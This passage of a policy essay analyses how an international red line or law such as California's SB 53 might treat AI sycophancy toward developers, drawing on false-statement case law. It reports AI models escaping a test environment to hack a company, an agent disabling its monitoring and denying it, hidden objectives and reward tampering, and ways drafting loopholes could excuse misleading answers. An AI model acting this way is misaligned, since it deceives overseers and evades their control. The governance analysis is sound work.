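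Many appeals courts had exempted the "exculpatory no", a simple denial of guilt. The justices rejected that exemption seven to two, according to Wallace (1998), in *Criminal Law*. Justice Scalia wrote that the law covered "any" false statement, that courts had no right to add exceptions, and that those who feared overzealous prosecutors should complain to Congress. He also doubted that an exemption would help, because an investigator could easily press a suspect to go beyond a bare denial and tell a more detailed lie.

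The restraint came from the Justice Department and Congress. Justice Ginsburg, who agreed with the result but disliked the law's breadth, noted that the Department had long discouraged prosecutors from charging people for simple denials. The Department's *Fraud Against the Government*, part of its manual for prosecutors, still contains that policy. Prosecutors are to read the policy narrowly, and it doesn't protect someone who volunteers an elaborate story or who lies after approaching the government for a benefit. Congress had also amended the law in 1996 to require that the false statement be material.

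*Brogan* is therefore a counterexample to the idea that trivial cases must make a broad rule unworkable. It is a less reassuring model for an international red line, because the Justice Department is one body applying one policy, whereas a red line would depend on many governments. Some might overlook flattery by their own companies' systems while citing it against foreign rivals. Quietly waiving most breaches also looks like the empty response that the objection predicts. Some critics, including the Heritage Foundation in *Time to Prune the Tree, Part 3*, would prefer to narrow the false-statement laws themselves, arguing that nobody wants every white lie to be a crime.

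Ginsburg also worried that investigators could manufacture a crime by asking a question they already knew the answer to, a problem that applies unusually well to AI. Four of the five payments Brogan was accused of taking were too old to prosecute, but a lie about them would be a new offense. As far as she could tell, his denial had "misled no one".

Tests for sycophancy work this way, since the tester already knows that 18 − 12 isn't 5. If every false agreement in a test were a breach, the developers who tested most would have the worst records, and the easiest way to comply would be to stop testing. We would then lose good evidence of how a system would treat an overseer who doesn't know the answer.

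The justices read the citizenship law in *Maslenjak* more narrowly. Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* explains that a broad reading would have stripped people of their citizenship for lying about their natural hair color. The difference came mostly from the wording of the two laws, so drafters who want to exclude trivial falsehoods can't rely on a judge to do it.

### What an exemption would let through

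Exempting sycophancy altogether would avoid a flood of trivial violations, but it would create a defense for the falsehoods that matter most. Suppose the developer with the flawed safety test releases the model, it causes serious damage, and a regulator asks why the reviewing system endorsed the test. The company could answer, perhaps truthfully, that the system was only agreeing with its user, as these systems do.

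The defense would be available very often, because any falsehood that matches what an overseer has hinted at could count as sycophantic under Li and colleagues' definition. Those are also the falsehoods an overseer is most likely to accept without checking.

A company could make the exemption for sycophancy apply by opening each audit question with a phrase such as "We're confident that the system can't break into a protected network." If the system falsely agreed, its answer would count as sycophancy and wouldn't breach the red line, even though the same answer to a neutral question would. The exemption would therefore reward companies for asking leading questions, which produce the worst evidence.

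The self-assessment case is the closest AI parallel to an exculpatory no, since the system only agrees that it lacks the ability. But the best argument for excusing Brogan was that the agents already knew the truth, whereas overseers usually ask about a dangerous ability because they don't know whether the system has it.

If mere agreement were exempt, regulators would have to prove in every serious case that the system meant to do more than please, and that would be hard. Informed researchers have already had a similar disagreement about which of the reward-code edits in Anthropic's tampering experiment were innocent. Courts avoid this argument under the rule in *Derry v. Peek*, which makes the motive for a known falsehood irrelevant.

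Tolerating small falsehoods could also make larger ones harder to detect. Suppose an overseer's log records 400 trivial false agreements in a typical week. If they occur independently, the weekly count will typically vary by about 20 (the square root of 400), so five additional dangerous ones would be hard to notice in the total. If the log normally recorded four a week, the count would typically vary by about two, and five more would be hard to miss. People may also stop reading a log whose entries are nearly always trivial.

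That is a good reason to reduce everyday sycophancy, but a weaker reason to put it under a red line. Developers can train a system to stop agreeing with wrong dates without governments treating those errors as emergencies. The worry that a damaging falsehood could be excused as mere agreement is more serious, because a red line should plainly cover such falsehoods. Together, the two risks count against both a rule that covers every flattering answer and a rule that excuses a damaging answer because it was flattering.

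Regulators who received 9,000 trivial reports would also soon know that their rule was too broad, whereas they might never see the cases that an overly generous exemption excused.

### Evidence for choosing between the risks

Developers could find out now how many breaches a rule would produce. They could sample their own staff's conversations with a system, repeat each question under a neutral prompt, and record whether a decision depended on the answer. If only a few dozen of 9,000 candidates turned out to be both false and important, the objection would lose most of its force against a rule limited to those. If thousands remained, the objection would apply even to that narrow rule, and the false answers would also be undermining the developer's oversight.

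It would also help to know whether different people pick out the same few dozen answers. In the pilot study by Li and colleagues, annotators agreed only moderately on whether a user had given a cue at all. If overseers in several countries disagreed as much about which answers mattered, governments would argue over individual cases, and the threshold would do little to keep trivial cases out.

Researchers could test the crying-wolf effect by giving review teams the same ten serious cases mixed with 50, 500 or 5,000 trivial ones and counting how many of the ten each team found. They could run the test with bare reports and again with transcripts ranked by importance. If teams using the ranked transcripts still found as many of the serious cases when there were more trivial ones, the comparison with banks would be much less worrying.

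Exempting sycophancy could also excuse serious deception. To measure this risk, researchers could collect known cases in which a system told its developers something false and damaging, then ask independent panels whether each was mere agreement. The exemption might be tolerable if it excused one case in a hundred, but excusing thirty would defeat the purpose of the rule. The panels should also see versions of the same cases in which the developer's question hints at the answer they want. If the hint alone led panels to excuse a breach, companies would soon learn to include one in their questions.

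## How a rule could be worded, tested on the four cases

Drafters who want a rule between banning all flattery and exempting it can start from two texts. Scientists proposed a red line on deception in Beijing in March 2024, and California enacted a definition of deception by AI models in September 2025. Neither text mentions sycophancy, so whether they cover it depends on how the court or regulator that decides on breaches reads a few ordinary words.

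### The Beijing clause

The scientists met as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Chinese and Western experts. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, they also presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic about it.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five red lines. Under the first four, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. Under the fifth, which covers deception, no system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four.

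"Misunderstand" is broad because it requires neither a false statement nor knowledge that a statement is false. The clause therefore leaves out the two elements of fraud that are hardest to apply to AI. A system could breach it by revealing only favorable facts about itself, or by honestly agreeing with a developer because it doesn't know what it can do.

The wording with "its" is much narrower, because it covers only misunderstandings that a system causes about itself. It would not cover the case of the flawed safety test, where the system endorses a test of a different model, even though the developer ends up badly misinformed. A developer could exploit this by having two systems vouch for each other, since neither would cause a misunderstanding about itself.

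The word "consistently" could include or exclude sycophancy, depending on how staff phrase their questions. Suppose staff ask the system in the self-assessment case 20 times whether it can break into a protected network. It denies the ability all ten times the question hints that it can't, and admits it all ten times the question is neutral. A system that was deliberately hiding the ability would deny it all 20 times. The word might therefore separate sycophancy from deliberate concealment, but only if someone at the company asks neutral questions, because both systems give the same answer when the question hints at it.

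"Cause" is awkward in the same case, because the developer already believed that the system lacked the ability. At most, the system's agreement prolonged that mistaken belief. To apply the clause, an adjudicator would have to ask whether an honest answer would have corrected the belief, which it very probably would have.

The phrase "be able to" is also a problem because, read literally, it forbids the ability to mislead, even if the system never uses it. A very capable system may have that ability simply because it is good with words.

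IDAIS would put the burden on developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross a red line. For sycophancy, a developer could partly meet that burden by asking the system about each dangerous ability in both leading and neutral ways, testing the ability directly, and showing that the answers match the results. An adjudicator would then only have to decide whether the evidence was good enough, which is far easier than proving what a system knew.

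### California's definition

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Such incidents include a model using "deceptive techniques" on its developer "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to bring it out, and it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

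This is a duty to report rather than a red line, so a developer breaks the law only if it fails to report a qualifying deception, not if its model deceives it. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) puts the maximum penalty for a large developer at $1 million per violation. The definition still matters beyond California, because SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026).

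The law treats deception as serious even before anyone gets hurt. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains that lawmakers, responding to opponents, limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. In the final text, deception requires only an increase in risk, while the other three categories require death, injury or some other harm. A red line would also need to cover deception that increases risk but has not yet caused harm.

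The law doesn't define "deceptive techniques", but "technique" suggests a method that someone chooses, which doesn't describe an automatic habit like sycophancy well. The word "to" in "to subvert" is a bigger obstacle. On the most natural reading, the model must act for the purpose of defeating the developer's controls, whereas flattery is aimed at approval. If an adjudicator read the phrase as being about effects, the false endorsement of a safety test could qualify, since a safety review is plausibly one of the developer's controls. Praise for an ordinary memo and agreement about a date wouldn't meet the definition on either reading.

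Requiring a catastrophic risk would exclude most of what remained. Under the law, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as an unsupervised cyberattack or evading human control.

Whether a false endorsement materially increases that risk depends on how one measures the increase. In the earlier example, an endorsed test had a 2.7% chance of being flawed with an honest reviewer and a 17.3% chance with a sycophantic one. If a model released after a flawed test has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe, ignoring all other sources of risk, is about 0.03% after an honest endorsement and 0.17% after a sycophantic one. The risk is about six times higher but rises by only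 about 0.15 percentage points, and the definition doesn't specify which figure counts.

Excluding evaluations addresses one of the objections to counting sycophancy, that developers who test heavily for deception would fill their own records with incidents. The exclusion needn't remove much evidence. If a system gives a false endorsement in ordinary work, the developer can repeat the question under a neutral prompt afterwards, and the exclusion still won't cover the original answer. But a developer could exploit the exclusion by labeling more and more of its everyday work as evaluation.

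A developer makes the first judgment about its own model, so it could also decide that an incident doesn't qualify. To challenge that decision, the state would have to show that the model used a deceptive technique against the developer's controls and that the risk of catastrophe had grown. The developer's obvious defense would be to call the behavior "just sycophancy", which would be fairly strong if "to subvert" refers to purpose.

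Events in 2026 suggest how high the law's thresholds are. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) recounts how two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the break-in, though the law didn't require it to. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state also considered the incident below the reporting threshold. Because a break-in isn't a lie to a developer, this doesn't settle what the deception clause means, but it would be odd if false praise qualified when a hack did not.

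OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation, when much of a system's flattery of its developers would occur. But OpenAI wants to cover only incidents that could compromise another company's security and confidential information, so a false endorsement would still not be covered.

SB 53 has a separate rule, much closer to the law of fraud, for what developers themselves say. They may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, unless they make it in good faith and it is reasonable under the circumstances. A company that publicly repeated its system's false self-assessment might escape liability because it had believed the system. The exception should be hard to use if the company got the assessment by asking a leading question, since relying on such an answer is hardly reasonable.

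ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an agent that removed a monitoring tool and then told its user it hadn't, which is a clear contrast to flattery.

### Hidden objectives and the word "material"

Both texts try to define deception. The 76 experts from 16 countries who met in London in December 2025 found deception easier to condemn than to define. They were attending a closed session on red lines at the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the law. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarizes the ideas that gathered notable support there, though not full consensus.

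Under the heading of losing control of AI, participants named "deceptive behavior due to hidden objectives" as an unacceptable risk. Their examples included systems that behave differently when they detect that someone is watching. But the red lines they discussed under that heading covered other behavior, such as systems modifying themselves, acquiring money and computing power, or coordinating in secret, and didn't include a general ban on deceiving developers.

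A ban limited to hidden objectives would cover very little sycophancy. The model that Marks and colleagues trained to please reward models and conceal that aim did have a hidden objective, so its flattery could count. Most flattering systems have no known hidden objective. The ban would not cover even the false endorsement of a safety test if the system gave it out of habit, although the developer would be just as misinformed. An adjudicator would also have to prove that the objective existed, and The Future Society lists the difficulty of discovering a powerful system's true goals among the main obstacles to enforcement. A developer could therefore benefit from not investigating its systems' motives closely.

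Participants at the same meeting had trouble with the word "material" when they discussed AI systems that manipulate the public, especially children. They found it hard to define how much manipulation is material or to prove that a system caused a particular psychological harm. Several argued that companies' demands for quantifiable evidence could mean some harms are never addressed.

That warning applies only partly to oversight. Psychological harm can take years to appear and differs from person to person, but a release decision has a date, a responsible team and usually a written justification, so an adjudicator can ask what a reasonable overseer needed to know that day. The participants' proposed remedy also suits oversight well. They suggested controlled studies that compare people working alone with people helped by AI. The same design could measure how many flawed safety tests reviewers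 accept with and without an AI system's endorsement.

### Forbidding knowing falsehoods

The simplest alternative is a ban on lying to overseers:

*An AI system must not tell an overseer anything that it knows to be false.*

"Knows" here has its fraud-law meaning, which includes not caring whether the statement is true. The rule would need an exception for falsehoods the overseer asks for, such as a fake email to test a spam filter.

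All four test cases could breach this rule, including the wrong date. An adjudicator would have to prove that the statement was false and that the system did not believe it. The second is hard to prove, because even a consistent answer under a neutral prompt doesn't show what the system believed when it agreed with the developer. Computing power is a minor obstacle, since repeating the test 50 times for each of 9,000 suspect answers takes 450,000 short runs, which a developer can automate.

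Perversely, a developer could also comply with the rule by making its system more gullible. A system that sincerely believes whatever its developers tell it never says anything it knows to be false, but it is useless as a check on their work. Less drastically, a developer could train the system to give vague answers that commit it to nothing, such as "that's a reasonable approach".

Adding materiality removes the trivial cases:

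*An AI system must not tell an overseer anything that it knows to be false about a matter that a reasonable overseer would consider important in deciding whether to train, test further, release or restrict an AI system.*

The rule no longer covers the wrong date or, in most circumstances, the praised memo. It still covers the safety test and the self-assessment. The adjudicator still has to prove what the system knew, and must also connect the falsehood to a decision. Records of each answer's purpose would help a great deal.

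A company shouldn't be able to avoid the rule by declaring in its policies that answers from AI systems are "advisory" and that no decision depends on them, because the test is whether the truth would have mattered to a reasonable overseer. Splitting one important question into 20 minor ones is more likely to work as an evasion. The remedy is to judge small errors together as well as separately, as the SEC recommended to auditors.

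Materiality doesn't solve the problem of gullible systems, but it reduces it, because a developer's opinion can hardly persuade a system reviewing a safety test that it performed a check it never made.

### A limit on the rate

A third design ignores individual answers and the system's state of mind:

*No developer may release an AI system that falsely agrees with its developers in more than 2% of standard test questions that it answers correctly under a neutral prompt.*

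This design does well on clarity, one of the three properties that the World Economic Forum article says a red line should have. An adjudicator needs only a good test and enough questions, but 500 may be too few. In a test of that size, a system exactly at the limit will falsely agree ten times on average. Chance will sometimes push the count higher, so a regulator who wants to be 95% sure of not punishing a compliant system can act only on a count of 16 or more. A system with a true rate of 3% would reach 16 in only about 43% of tests. With 5,000 questions, the threshold would be 117, and the same system would reach it almost every time.

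Whoever chooses the questions largely decides the result. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rates of 41.9% on moral questions and 0.3% on chemistry questions would average about 21% on a test split equally between the two. If a similar limit applied to praise, the model would pass a test with 97% chemistry questions, where its average would be about 1.5%. A developer could also train the system on questions like those in the test, or the system could behave better when it recognizes a test.

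A more basic objection is that a red line is absolute, whereas a rate limit allows some violations. Under a 2% limit, a system that checks 5,000 safety tests could wrongly endorse 100 of them without breaching the rule, which would treat those endorsements the same as 100 wrong dates. Separate limits for each subject would reduce this problem but not remove it. The number chosen would also be hard to defend. Participants at the Athens Roundtable likewise thought any threshold for AI systems that improve themselves would be contentious.

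### A red line with a lesser duty below it

Rates are better suited to a duty that developers can fail by degrees. The last design combines such a duty with a narrow red line:

*An AI system must not mislead an overseer about a dangerous ability, or about the evidence that an AI system is safe, if it knows better or does not care whether what it conveys is true. Developers must measure their systems' sycophancy toward overseers, report it by subject, and correct it where it is high.*

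The first sentence is close to the ban on material falsehoods but covers fewer subjects. Suppose a developer says that a training run will take three weeks, and the system agrees although its own estimate is ten. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to start the run, so agreeing would breach that ban. It would not justify an international response, and this wording would put it under the lesser duty. The word "mislead" is broader than "tell" because it also covers half-truths.

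The lesser duty doesn't require proof of what a system knew. An adjudicator would ask whether the developer had run the tests, reported the results honestly and acted on them. If someone discovered the flaw in the safety test but nobody could establish whether the system had noticed it, the developer would still have to report the false endorsement and fix the behavior. Under either ban on knowing falsehoods, the case would fail for lack of proof.

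Two tiers give developers a reason to put serious cases in the lower one, because they would rather report a false endorsement as sycophancy than as a breach of a red line. Drafters can limit this by sorting cases by subject before anyone considers motive. Any false answer about a dangerous ability or safety evidence would go to the regulator, who would then decide what the system knew.

Some companies already do part of what the lesser duty would require. OpenAI has promised to test for sycophancy before releases, which is more binding than Anthropic's measurements of real conversations because the results can stop a release. Anthropic's figures are more informative, since they show which subjects attract the most flattery. Both efforts grew out of conversations with ordinary users, and the lesser duty would have to extend them to conversations with the companies' own staff and outside auditors.

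These are also voluntary practices that a company can drop. Participants at the Athens Roundtable thought regulators should measure whether companies keep their existing safety commitments, and SB 53 offers a way to do that. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. A company that wrote sycophancy tests for its AI reviewers into that framework would face a penalty for skipping them. But the law doesn't prescribe particular standards, so the company decides what to promise. Another idea from the Roundtable was to license independent organizations to check AI systems against requirements set by governments, which would at least stop developers from choosing the requirements themselves.

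### How the wordings treat the four cases

| Wording | Praised memo | Wrong date | Flawed safety test | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing clause | No breach | No breach | No breach, because the test is of another model | Breach, if the system misleads people consistently |
| SB 53 | Not reportable | Not reportable | Reportable only if "to subvert" covers effects and catastrophic risk rises | Same as the safety test |
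| Every knowing falsehood | Breach, if the praise misreports the system's assessment | Breach, if the system knew | Breach, if the system knew | Breach, if the system knew |
| Material knowing falsehoods | Usually no breach | No breach | Breach, if the system knew | Breach, if the system knew |
| Limit on the rate | Counts only if the test covers praise | Counts toward the limit | Counts the same as a wrong date | Counts the same as a wrong date |
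| Red line with a lesser duty | Lesser duty | Lesser duty | Red line if the system knew, otherwise lesser duty | Red line if the system knew, otherwise lesser duty |

Only the ban on every knowing falsehood makes the wrong date a breach in its own right. The praised memo is treated almost the same way. A breach is hard to prove in the date case because the developer may have persuaded the system that the date was right, and in the memo case because "excellent" is vague.

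The wordings differ most on the flawed safety test, the case in which flattery leads most directly to the release of an unsafe model. The Beijing clause doesn't cover it because "its" limits the clause to the system's own likelihood or capability of crossing a red line. Changing "its" to "any AI system's" would fix that and also cover AI reviewers, which matters more as developers hand more of their safety work to AI. SB 53 could cover the case with an equally small change, from "to subvert" to "in a way that subverts".

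In the self-assessment case, the wordings give different results if the system doesn't know that it can break into a protected network. Its agreement could still breach the Beijing clause, but it wouldn't breach any of the bans on knowing falsehoods. One can argue that the Beijing clause takes the better approach, because the developer is equally wrong about the danger whether the system was lying or ignorant, and the sensible first response in both cases is to hold the release and test the ability. Fraud law considers what a person knew partly because it would be unfair to brand an honest person a fraudster, but that concern is much weaker when the consequences fall on a product and the company that sells it.

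The argument for requiring knowledge is that systems make many honest mistakes about themselves, and a rule that treated each one as deception would record many breaches that show only ignorance. Knowledge also affects what an overseer should do after testing the ability. If the system didn't know, the overseer can correct the record and carry on, but if it knew and agreed anyway, the overseer also needs to check every other assurance it has given about safety.
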